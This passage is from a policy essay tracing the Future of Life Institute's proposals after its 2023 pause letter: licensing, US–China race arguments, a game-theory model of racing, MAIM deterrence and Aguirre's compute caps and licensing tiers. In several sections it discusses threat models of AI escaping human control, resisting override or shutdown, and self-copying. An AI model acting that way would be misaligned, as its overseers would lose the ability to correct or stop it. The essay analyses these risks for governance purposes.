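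On the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers debated extracts from the article, one commenter replied that this made sense only to someone almost certain of disaster, as Yudkowsky was. The commenter wrote that most experts put the probability below 20%, which would make bombing Chinese data centres "absolutely insane". Another warned against drastic action based on an outlying opinion. These replies concern his methods of enforcement more than his estimate of the time needed. FLI argued only that in six months laboratories could write protocols and governments could start building institutions, not that anyone could solve the problem of controlling superhuman AI in that time.

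Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, who had also been at Asilomar, thought that FLI was asking for too much. They explained why in an online discussion in April, published as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. Ng argued that a model better than GPT-4 would help people in education and health care, so delaying it would do harm. He also thought that competing laboratories would not slow down voluntarily and that forcing them to by law would be terrible policy. LeCun compared the proposal with the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press. He wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone.

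LeCun weakened this distinction when he described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development rather than research. If he was right, the pause would have mostly affected the kind of activity he was willing to regulate. The remaining dispute was over when to intervene. LeCun favoured releasing a product on a small scale and correcting it when real harm appeared, as engineers had done with cars and aircraft. Benjamin Rosman, a signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, accepted that software normally improves this way but thought developers might get only one attempt with AI.

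The two sides also disagreed about how easily people could undo a mistake. FLI had compared its pause to the one that led to the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Ng rejected the comparison because a government can order a company to shut down its servers, whereas nobody can recall an escaped virus. FLI's companion paper contains a counterexample from early March 2023, when somebody leaked LLaMA, a language model made by LeCun's employer, Meta, onto the internet, where anyone could copy it. The leak did no damage on the scale of a pandemic, but shutting down Meta's servers would not have removed the copies, so Ng's safeguard works only while a developer keeps control of its model.

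Both men also relied on a forecast that AGI was far off. Ng imagined perhaps 30 or 50 more years of progress before AGI and could not see how a six-month delay would help. LeCun thought it premature to discuss the safety of systems nobody could yet design, and compared it to designing seat belts before there were cars. A pause in 2023 would have wasted time if AGI was decades away, but if it was only a few years away, six months would have been a substantial part of the time left to prepare.

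Some people who favoured pausing in principle raised a related objection about timing. *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the debate on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out the case for a "surgical" pause just before AI becomes dangerous. Safety researchers learn more from advanced systems than from primitive ones, so six months would be more useful to them later. But it is hard to know when to begin. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would use test results instead of a date. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would halt certain work, and other developers would be notified and halt related work. They would resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. This would require reliable tests and developers willing to report their own failures.

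### What happened next

No leading developer paused. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter on 29 March. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a different statement, along with Hinton and more than 350 others. Goudarzi (2023) reported that it was a single sentence, which called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no demands on the companies. The same day, FLI complained in *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and that competition had if anything intensified.

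Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, founded his own AI company, xAI, and announced it that July. Critics had suspected his motives from the start. Reuters described his foundation as a major donor to FLI, and Platformer cited a report that he was its main funder, although FLI traces its endowment to Buterin. Founding xAI fits the suspicion that some signatories wanted time to catch up, but it doesn't prove that Musk signed in bad faith. He had said in 2017 that companies have to race when their competitors do, so he could sincerely have wanted everyone to stop and still have built a rival to OpenAI when nobody did. Either way, FLI was left with a prominent supporter who was adding to the race.

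When the six months ran out, FLI called for regulation rather than another six-month pause. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), published on 21 September, it asked governments to require that large concentrations of compute be registered and powerful systems audited. Developers would also need a licence to deploy such systems, and would have to prove them safe, secure and ethical to get one. Aguirre said that governments needed the legal and technical capacity to halt dangerous development, and that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". FLI also sent recommendations to the organisers of Britain's AI safety summit that autumn, including a draft declaration on AI safety.

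On 25 October FLI and the youth organisation Encode Justice addressed a letter to leading members of the US Congress. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* supported a federal licensing system like one that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. The most capable models would face the strictest scrutiny, and evaluators would test for bias and manipulation as well as for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. The proposal was in effect a second reply to the *Stochastic Parrots* authors, because one licence would cover both the harms they cared about and those that FLI feared. The two organisations also wanted binding international agreements that included China.

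| Question | The pause letter, March 2023 | The licensing letter, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | AI laboratories, and governments if the laboratories don't act quickly | The US Congress |
| What is to stop? | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Deploying advanced AI without a licence |
| For how long? | At least six months | No end date |
| What would end the restriction? | The passage of time, or confidence that the risks are manageable | For each system, proof that it is safe and that its benefits outweigh its risks |
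| Who enforces it? | The laboratories, with governments as a fallback | A federal oversight body |

The licensing proposal was stricter than the pause in that it would have been permanent and legally binding, and it put the burden of proof on developers. It was milder in that a company could have kept training larger models as long as it did not deploy them without permission. It therefore would not have covered dangers that arise inside the laboratory, such as a system escaping its operators' control during testing. FLI's April recommendation on compute would have covered some of these dangers by requiring a risk assessment before training.

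Some people who did not much mind the pause's failure also opposed licensing. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably be ineffective or would concentrate power in a few hands. He feared that if only licensed companies could offer the most capable models, the rest of society would lose the means to study them and defend itself. FLI also worried about concentrated power, but in companies that answered to no regulator. Which danger is greater depends largely on whether the regulator stays independent of the companies it licenses. *AI Regulation*, an essay by Stanford scholars, examines registration, licensing and auditing and warns that such proposals often do not fit the problems they are meant to solve, or are technically or institutionally infeasible.

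Others, including the new protest group PauseAI, took up the demand for a halt. In November, Aguirre published the first version of an essay arguing for limits on AGI itself.

### FLI's claim of success

FLI maintained that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". In its September statement, it said that since the letter the EU had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings, the White House had called emergency meetings, and polls had shown that Americans wanted AI to slow down.

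The sequence alone doesn't show that the letter caused any of this. ChatGPT had already made AI an everyday topic, GPT-4 came out a week before the letter's date, and the EU had been working on its law since 2021. There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that FLI probably brought forward a debate GPT-4 would have started anyway and that it made a halt one of the options under discussion. When UNESCO urged governments to apply its ethical principles for AI faster, it cited the letter, according to FLI, and three international standards bodies responded to the letter directly. Many of the signatories in the MIT study had signed to attract this kind of attention and thought it had worked, although they weren't neutral judges.

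Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, said he had signed to make experts' growing fears known and see how people responded, and he called the results "mindblowing". In the same September statement, Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had also signed, complained that there had been plenty of talk and publicity but "not enough action". He pointed out that legislators had yet to pass a new law and that no major company had committed to disclosing its models' training data.

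## Opposition to a US–China race and an AGI Manhattan Project

In 2023, when people objected that China would overtake the United States during a pause in AI development, FLI replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That reply does not work for a longer pause. During 2024, several influential writers argued that the United States must build AGI before China does. FLI disagreed and wanted governments to stay out of such a race. In particular, it opposed a national AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

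### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman AI, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought AGI could arrive as early as 2027. He also had money at stake. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner (2024) begins the argument for racing with military power. He cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed a very large Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would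 be as decisive as the coalition's was. The leader might even be able to find and destroy its rival's nuclear submarines, and nuclear weapons would then no longer deter it.

He thought China could compete. It could make adequate AI chips, though at two or three times the cost for the same performance. In ten years it had built about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. And it could steal the most important algorithms, because American laboratories guarded them badly. If China's rulers won, they could police the country with obedient robots and would never fear a coup or rebellion, so their rule might be permanent.

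Aschenbrenner wants democracies to win by a wide margin partly for safety. He accepts that developers may struggle to control superhuman systems and may have to slow down at a critical moment, perhaps by six months. A country could slow down that much and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months.

He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because cheating would be too tempting. The arms-control agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win the race by secretly breaking an agreement. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that America would win.

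This reasoning depends on an American lead that Aschenbrenner himself expected to disappear unless the laboratories became much more secure. If China can steal each advance, faster American research also speeds up China and produces the close race that he considers most dangerous. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that *Situational Awareness* may also have helped to start the race it describes, because governments are more likely to treat AI as a fight for national survival if influential people tell them it is one. The objection has some force, since Aschenbrenner wrote of what would follow "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI, which implies that it had not yet done so.

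Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His "entente" was a coalition of democracies that would gain at least a temporary lead in powerful AI by protecting its supply chain, "scaling quickly" and denying its adversaries chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, much as the United States had shared civilian nuclear technology under the Atoms for Peace programme in the 1950s. More and more countries would join, until even the worst adversaries were better off giving up the contest. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead. In a later essay, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he added that democracies should use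 AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended that the government fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would give long-term contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the project's supplies its highest priority. The commission defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans in every cognitive domain and surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. FLI later called AI of this kind superintelligence and asked the government to prohibit it.

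Congress did not have to follow the recommendation, but within days Tegmark called it "scientific fraud" in a statement on FLI's website. He argued that nobody knew how to control the system the commission wanted to acquire.

### Tegmark's reply

Tegmark had set out his full argument a month earlier, in an essay directed mainly at Amodei. In an arms race, wrote Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He called the race to AGI a "suicide race", because both sides lose massively if either of them finishes. ("Hopium" is slang for comforting but false hope.)

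He argues that if the West races, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. They will then probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. Uncontrolled AGI, in his view, would overthrow every government, including the one that built it, so neither side would gain anything by winning.

Tegmark spent most of the essay defending the second step. He pointed out that forecasts of AGI had shortened from decades to a few years, while research on controlling it had progressed more slowly than many experts expected. Much of that research consisted of training language models not to say harmful things, which he compared to teaching a committed Nazi to hide his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and thought researchers had barely begun to study how to control such hybrids.

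He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He argued that any company claiming to have a secret plan was lying, because it would want the winner's AGI to be under control if it lost the race, and so would share the plan. But a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful, so a company might keep a real plan secret to avoid helping its rivals finish first.

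The first step is also questionable. Amodei wanted to deny China chips so that it could not keep up, in which case China might want to race but be unable to. Tegmark did not discuss how well denying chips would work. But his third step doesn't require a close race, because an uncontrollable system would be just as dangerous if a country with no competitors built it.

As an alternative to the entente, Tegmark proposed that countries go "full steam ahead" with tool AI. He thought it could deliver almost everything people wanted from AI, including new medicines and safer roads. Each country would adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. Developers of AGI would have to give numerical guarantees like those for nuclear reactors, whose risk of meltdown must be below 0.0001% a year. Until they could, AGI would stay off the market like an unapproved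 drug. The standards would also cover the development of potentially uncontrollable AGI. Once the United States and China had each adopted such standards, they would have a reason to press other countries to follow.

| Question | The tool AI strategy in *The Hopium Wars* |
|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | National governments, above all those of the United States and China |
| What is to stop? | Deploying AGI, and developing AGI that may be uncontrollable |
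| For how long? | No end date; Tegmark thought a couple of decades would be worth the wait |
| What would end the restriction? | Quantitative evidence that the system is safe |
| Who enforces it? | National regulators, and later the United States and China together |

This is a conditional prohibition, proposed a year before FLI's statement on superintelligence. It is stricter than the licensing system FLI had supported in October 2023, which did not restrict training. The condition for lifting it is purely technical, and the public would have no say in whether that condition had been met, although Tegmark wrote in the same essay that all of humanity should have a say in its destiny.

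Two readers' comments identify the essay's weakest points. One reader thought the main question was whether loss of control is more likely, or worse, than permanent authoritarian rule, and guessed that Amodei feared the second more. Another objected to Tegmark's line that "the only winning move is not to play", taken from the film *WarGames*, and replied that the winning move is agreement, which is quite different. A country that declines to race while its rival continues is still affected by whatever the rival builds.

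### Aguirre's reply

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre (2025) takes up Tegmark's third step and asks what it would mean for people to control a superintelligence. He lists five requirements. People would have to be able to understand what it was doing, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that they could do none of this reliably.

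One of Aguirre's reasons is that control is adversarial, and people would be up against something faster and better at strategy than they are. Another is the difference in speed, which would remain even if the system were cooperative. Aguirre imagines a human chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the company's rate, so the company does nearly a year of business in what feels to the executive like a week. The employees may be loyal, but the executive can't follow what they are doing, and any order is out of date before it arrives. He also argues that competition weakens control, because companies and governments under pressure hand over more decisions to their AI systems.

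He concludes that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it stops giving people power the way a tool does and begins to absorb that power. He argues that the first country to build superintelligence would possess it only briefly, if at all, so the race would decide only who released it. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the warning in his newsletter, *Import AI 435*, writing that people who survived such a system would still have disempowered themselves without meaning to.

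Aguirre makes no policy proposals in *Control Inversion*, though he had proposed limits on AGI earlier that year in *Keep the Future Human*. He concedes that a controlled superintelligence might be possible if developers built it from formally verified components, meaning ones mathematically proved to behave as specified, and extended its abilities very gradually. His claim is therefore about the current path of AI development.

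Aguirre's conclusion does not show that nobody could win the race, for two reasons. First, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive, and a government might keep control long enough to defeat its rival and lose control afterwards. The outcome would be bad overall, but the race would still have looked worth winning at the time. Second, Aguirre distinguishes control from alignment, which means that a system has goals its makers would endorse. A government might lose control of an aligned system and still like the results. His arguments are strongest on control, so someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy could accept most of them and still want to race.

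### A two-country game

A simple model helps locate the disagreement. Suppose the United States and China each choose either to race for superintelligence or to stop. If both stop, each gets 3, because they still have tool AI and neither dominates the other. If both race, each is equally likely to win. A country that wins and keeps control of its system gets 10, and its rival gets −10. If anyone builds superintelligence, people lose control of it with probability *p*, in which case both countries get −100. The numbers are illustrative.

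Against a country that has stopped, racing is worth on average

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*.

Stopping is worth 3, so racing is better than stopping only if 10 − 110*p* > 3, meaning *p* is below 7/110, or about 6.4%.

When *p* is below 6.4%, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both might prefer that neither raced. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in it each country has little reason to trust the other's promise to stop. The situation changes above 6.4%. When *p* is 10%, the average results are as follows, with the American result first.

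| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States stops** | 3, 3 | −19, −1 |
| **The United States races** | −1, −19 | −10, −10 |

If China stops, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by stopping and −1 by racing, so it has no reason to break an agreement. But if China races, the United States gets −19 by stopping and −10 by racing, so it races as well. Both countries stopping and both countries racing are therefore stable outcomes, and the one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

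How much trust would stopping require? Let *q* be the probability that the rival really stops. Stopping is the better choice if

*q* > 10(1 − *p*) / (3 + 100*p*).

The countries need less trust in each other when the technology is more dangerous. When *p* is 10%, each country has to be at least 69% confident that the other will stop. The required confidence falls to 35% when *p* is 20%, and to 9% when *p* is 50%.

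Aschenbrenner could accept this model and still recommend racing. He thinks a wide lead would give America time for safety work, which lowers *p*. If it lowered *p* to 3%, racing against a country that had stopped would be worth 6.7, more than twice as much as stopping. He would also object that −10 is far too mild for permanent rule by a dictator. If losing is worth −50, the 6.4% threshold does not change, because a country whose rival has stopped can't lose to it. But when *p* is 10%, the confidence a country needs that its rival will stop rises from 69% to 87%, so fear of China makes an agreement harder to reach, though no less valuable.

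Tegmark thinks tool AI can deliver most of the benefits of AGI, so he would put the value of mutual stopping well above 3. If that value were 8, racing against a stopped rival would be the better choice only if *p* were below 1.8%.

His claim that each country would restrict AGI purely out of self-interest is harder to defend. In this model, a country whose rival is racing does better to race too, unless loss of control is certain. The claim works only if a second racer makes the race more dangerous, as Tegmark believes it does by causing both sides to cut corners. If *p* is 10% when one country builds superintelligence without competition, a country that stops while its rival carries on gets −19. If a two-sided race raises *p* above 19%, racing is worth less than −19, so the country does better to drop out and let its rival win. His argument therefore depends on racing itself adding a lot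 of danger, which he asserts but doesn't try to measure.

So the dispute is mostly about the size of *p* and about trust. No experiment has measured *p*, and informed people's estimates range from near zero to near certainty.

### Deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a solution that would require less trust. States would deter one another from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. A state that saw a rival close to dominance would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking its data centres. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It opposed an American Manhattan Project because China would notice it and have every reason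 to disrupt it. Aschenbrenner had also expected countries to be tempted to attack each other's computing clusters, but he saw this as a danger, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped the threat would keep the peace.

In the game, a threat of sabotage can deter a country from racing even when *p* is low. If *p* is 2%, racing against a stopped rival is worth 7.8, and stopping is worth 3. Racing becomes worth less than stopping if there is more than about a 62% chance that the rival wrecks the project and leaves the racing country with nothing.

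For Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to work, each side has to see what the other is building, agree roughly on what would justify an attack, and believe that an attack on a data centre would not lead to a wider war. In 2023, Yudkowsky had proposed airstrikes on data centres to enforce a worldwide ban. MAIM does not require a ban, so each government would have to judge for itself when a rival had gone too far.

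The proposal also deals mainly with governments. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought competition of any kind, not only between states, was likely to push people into risking loss of control. Two American companies can race each other while China does nothing, and a Chinese threat would restrain them only if it led the American government to step in. Mowshowitz also pointed out that people who are only nominally in charge of a system have lost control of it. A foreign intelligence service would find this very hard to detect.

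### Would China stop?

The most common objection to FLI's position is that China would keep racing even if the United States stopped. In 2024 there was little direct evidence for or against this. By late 2026 the leaders of both countries had spoken publicly about the subject, and the American president had been much more enthusiastic about racing than China's leader.

On 22 September 2026 Donald Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins Superintelligence wins" and that America was ahead of China "by a lot" (Innocent, 2026, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*). In the same speech he announced that the American government would now call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so he was not necessarily talking about AI that outperforms every human. He granted that the technology brought challenges but mocked people who expected it to kill everyone. He said the United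 States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control it. Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, contrasted the speech with recent calls by Altman and Amodei for more regulation and for "pacing" the technology. Two years after proposing that democracies scale quickly, Amodei was asking for something closer to what FLI wanted.

Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit two days later. He urged both countries to keep AI under "human control", The New Indian Express reported in *Trump hails 'great friendship'* (2026), but he did not offer to stop or slow its development. Both leaders had rebuffed American technology companies' calls for a slower pace, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Neither country had joined the more than 20 others whose leaders asked that month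 for binding safety measures, the news agency AFP reported in *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* (2026).

The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements. The texts are almost identical, but the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". Neither text restricts what anyone may build. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack and would give officials some practice in dealing with each other.

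They had to overcome considerable suspicion. Before the visit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI. Someone who believes this will probably see an American proposal to slow down as a trick to protect America's lead, much as Aschenbrenner expected China to cheat on a treaty.

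*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Xi's measured tone with Trump's repeated dismissals of the fear that AI could threaten humanity. But a cautious government may still race. Aschenbrenner had predicted that governments that took the danger seriously would also see how much they could gain by winning, and Xi's remarks about human control are consistent with that prediction.

The game suggests why concern on one side is not enough to prevent a race. Suppose that China's leaders put *p*, the probability of disaster, at 20% and America's put it at 1%. The Americans will race whatever China does. The Chinese know this and expect a payoff of −28 if they stop and −20 if they race, so they race too. In late 2026, Beijing had at least as much reason as Washington to object that the other side would not stop.

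Other groups have sought an agreement that would require less of both countries. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries would keep working towards superintelligence, but slowly, and would publish everything except their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. FLI does not want companies to work towards superintelligence at all, but either agreement would depend on each country being able to check the other's compliance.

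FLI has called for funding to develop that kind of verification for a US–China deal, and MIRI's draft treaty contains one detailed plan for it. Inspections and chip monitoring would raise *q*, each country's confidence that the other has stopped. They would also answer Aschenbrenner's argument about secret cheating if inspectors could detect a violation before it produced a decisive lead. But verification would not persuade a government to stop if it considers loss of control very unlikely, because in the game such a government prefers to race even when it is certain that its rival has stopped.

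## "Keep the Future Human": limits on AGI and a plan for tool AI

Tegmark's plan for tool AI left most of the rules to future regulators, and in March 2025 Aguirre tried to write them in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. The essay proposes numerical limits on compute, a liability regime and a licensing scheme, and it is the most detailed programme to come out of FLI. Aguirre presents it as his own opinion, not FLI's official position, though he calls the two "compatible". FLI holds the copyright to the essay's website and promoted the essay to more than 44,000 newsletter subscribers in *Recommendations for the AI Action Plan*.

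Aguirre had already made this argument more than a year earlier. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024), a revised version of his November 2023 essay, called for an "indefinite hard limit" on the computation used to train a neural network.

### AGI as an overlap of three properties

Aguirre considers "human-level AI" a poor definition of AGI, because humans differ and AI already beats them at some tasks. He takes the three letters to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and uses the term for systems with a high degree of all three.

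A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. A system also qualifies if someone could "easily" make it do so. Strong generality means it handles a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones. Strong intelligence means it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

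| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| GPT-4 | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| An "oracle" that answers questions at expert level and takes no actions | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| AGI | Strong | Strong | Strong |

Every system in the table except AGI is a tool in Aguirre's sense, because the property it lacks gives people a way to stay in charge. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. AlphaFold outperforms biologists, but only at one task, and it takes no actions. An oracle could do much of an expert's thinking, but nothing happens until a person acts, so it works at that person's speed. AGI would have none of these limits and could replace a worker entirely.

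Aguirre acknowledges that tools carry risks. He compares them to a chainsaw, and AGI to a pet tiger, and he thinks systems with two strong properties will take major efforts to manage. But like Tegmark, he expects tools to provide almost everything people want from AI. His best example is AlphaFold, which needed about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost".

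### Counting and capping compute

To cap compute, a government needs a way to count it. Under Aguirre's rule, developers would count every computation that could have changed a model's output, including data preparation, training and fine-tuning. If they trained the model on text written by another AI system, they would add that system's compute as well. For example, companies often train a small model to imitate a large one. If the large model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the small one 10²⁵, the small model's total would be 5.1 × 10²⁶. This prevents developers from presenting a very capable model as a modest one.

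The rule may have a loophole because it counts compute only back to the last point where a person made a "significant change" to the input. A company might pay people to edit AI-written data, then leave out the compute used to generate that data.

Developers would report any model that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total or runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, a speed that required about 1,000 of the Nvidia chips common in early 2025. At first they would submit estimates each quarter. Later, every output would carry cryptographic proof of the compute used to produce it.

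The caps are a hundred times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation. A company with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would take

10²⁷ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁸ seconds,

or a little over three years, to reach the training cap. With 100,000 chips it would take less than four months, and a system that ran on all of them at once would also be at the operating cap.

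Aguirre wants the operating cap because people can't supervise something that works far faster than they do. The cap he chose is so high that it would not, by itself, keep AI at a pace people can follow. In the 2024 version, he estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs at most 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text at human speed. On that estimate, an operator could run the equivalent of 10,000 such models at once without exceeding the cap, though a much larger model would reach it with fewer copies.

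The chips would help enforce the limits. A "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, would license a certain amount of computation at a time, and the chips would stop when the licence ran out. The governor could also check the chips' location by timing their replies to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. Aguirre thinks this is practical because so few firms are involved. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips.

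In his example, the American government begins by asking companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year it requires them to register large runs and requires chipmakers to build in the controls. The United States, China and the other countries that make advanced chips then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The caps become law in the member countries, and countries that stay out can't buy the best chips.

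### Liability and safety tiers

In April 2023, FLI recommended strict liability for all developers of general-purpose AI. Aguirre reserves it for systems that are strong in all three properties, but makes it harsher. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could also order a company to stop dangerous work before anyone was hurt.

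A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it is reliably safe and controllable. An agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve the evidence. A developer could also qualify by using no more than a tenth of the compute the caps allow, and would need only credible estimates to show this. This exemption fits badly with the rest of the scheme, because a fully autonomous, expert-level system would escape strict liability if its developer could train it with that little compute.

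Liability applies only after harm or the threat of it, so Aguirre adds licensing in five tiers. Most of the requirements involve a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and use |
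| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, with a kill switch nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre writes that "we must not build AGI", but under his plan a developer could get a licence for AGI below the caps, which falls into RT-3. He hopes the guarantees and liability will be so demanding that companies give up on AGI until they can make it controllable. The ban on AGI is therefore conditional, and any developer can try to meet the condition. Only an international agreement to raise the caps could lift the ban on RT-4 systems.

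### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a general assistant with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, including the compute used to produce its training data. The assistant matches experts in law, medicine and programming, runs at 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and only answers questions.

The company has to report the model's compute because it exceeds both reporting thresholds. The model uses 30% of the compute allowed for training and 2% of the compute allowed for operation. Since it is general and intelligent but not autonomous, it belongs in RT-2. The company registers it before training begins. Before release, independent auditors attack the model, both as ordinary users and with access to its internal workings, and authorities in every country where it will be available have to approve the safety case. The model used too much compute for the automatic exemption from strict liability, so to get an exemption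 the company has to show that the model is passive and would remain so after modest changes.

A few months later the company adds software that lets the model make plans, browse the web and run programs for a day at a time. The model is now strong in all three properties, so it moves into RT-3. The company must guarantee that the risk of major harm is below the authorised level, and provide evidence that the model is controllable, resists misuse and is aligned with human values. The company is also strictly liable for any damage.

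It also should have given the authority a safety plan before training, which ended months ago. If the new software was easy to write, the model arguably had strong autonomy from the start, because Aguirre's definition includes systems that someone could easily make autonomous. A careful regulator would then have put the question-answering version in RT-3 too.

For its next model, the company again uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but part of the training data comes from another model that took 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the new model falls in RT-4 and is illegal, although neither training run alone exceeded the cap.

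### What hardened after the early essay

| | *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|
| Compute records | A register of training runs above 1% of the cap | A register, and eventually proof of the compute behind every output |
| Liability | No proposal | Strict for AGI, with criminal penalties in the worst cases |
| Rules below the caps | Minimal international standards, which "may" follow | Tiered licensing, with approval before the training of AGI |
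| Changes to the caps | An agency may raise them if that is safe | An agency may raise or lower them |

Some of the limits became looser, however. In the early essay, Aguirre left the exact caps open but wanted to stop at roughly the level of GPT-4, because nobody knew how much further AI could advance before people lost control. As examples, he used 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for operation. By 2025 he had raised the first figure a hundredfold and the second ten-thousandfold. He set the new training cap above the compute used for any model existing at the time, so it would not have made any of them illegal.

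Aguirre also made the initial American pause easier to end. He first described it as indefinite, but in the 2025 version the United States may lift it if other countries refuse to follow. The early essay opposed any neural network that was better than nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks, which would include a passive oracle. In 2025 he was willing to license such an oracle. The later programme was more detailed and legally demanding, but it would have permitted more capable AI.

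### Advice to the White House

In the same month, FLI sent its own recommendations to the Trump administration, which had asked for comments on the AI Action Plan it was preparing. More than 8,000 people and organisations responded, according to *The White House AI Action Plan* by Mark Brakel, FLI's policy director. Jason Van Beek, who had advised the Republican Senate leader John Thune for 20 years before joining FLI, wrote FLI's submission.

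In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, Van Beek (2025) asked for a moratorium on developing AI systems that could escape human control, including systems able to improve or copy themselves. The Asilomar principle on recursive self-improvement had only required strict control of such systems. Van Beek wrote that the moratorium would give people time to develop safeguards and rules, but he did not specify how long it should last or how officials would decide which systems could escape.

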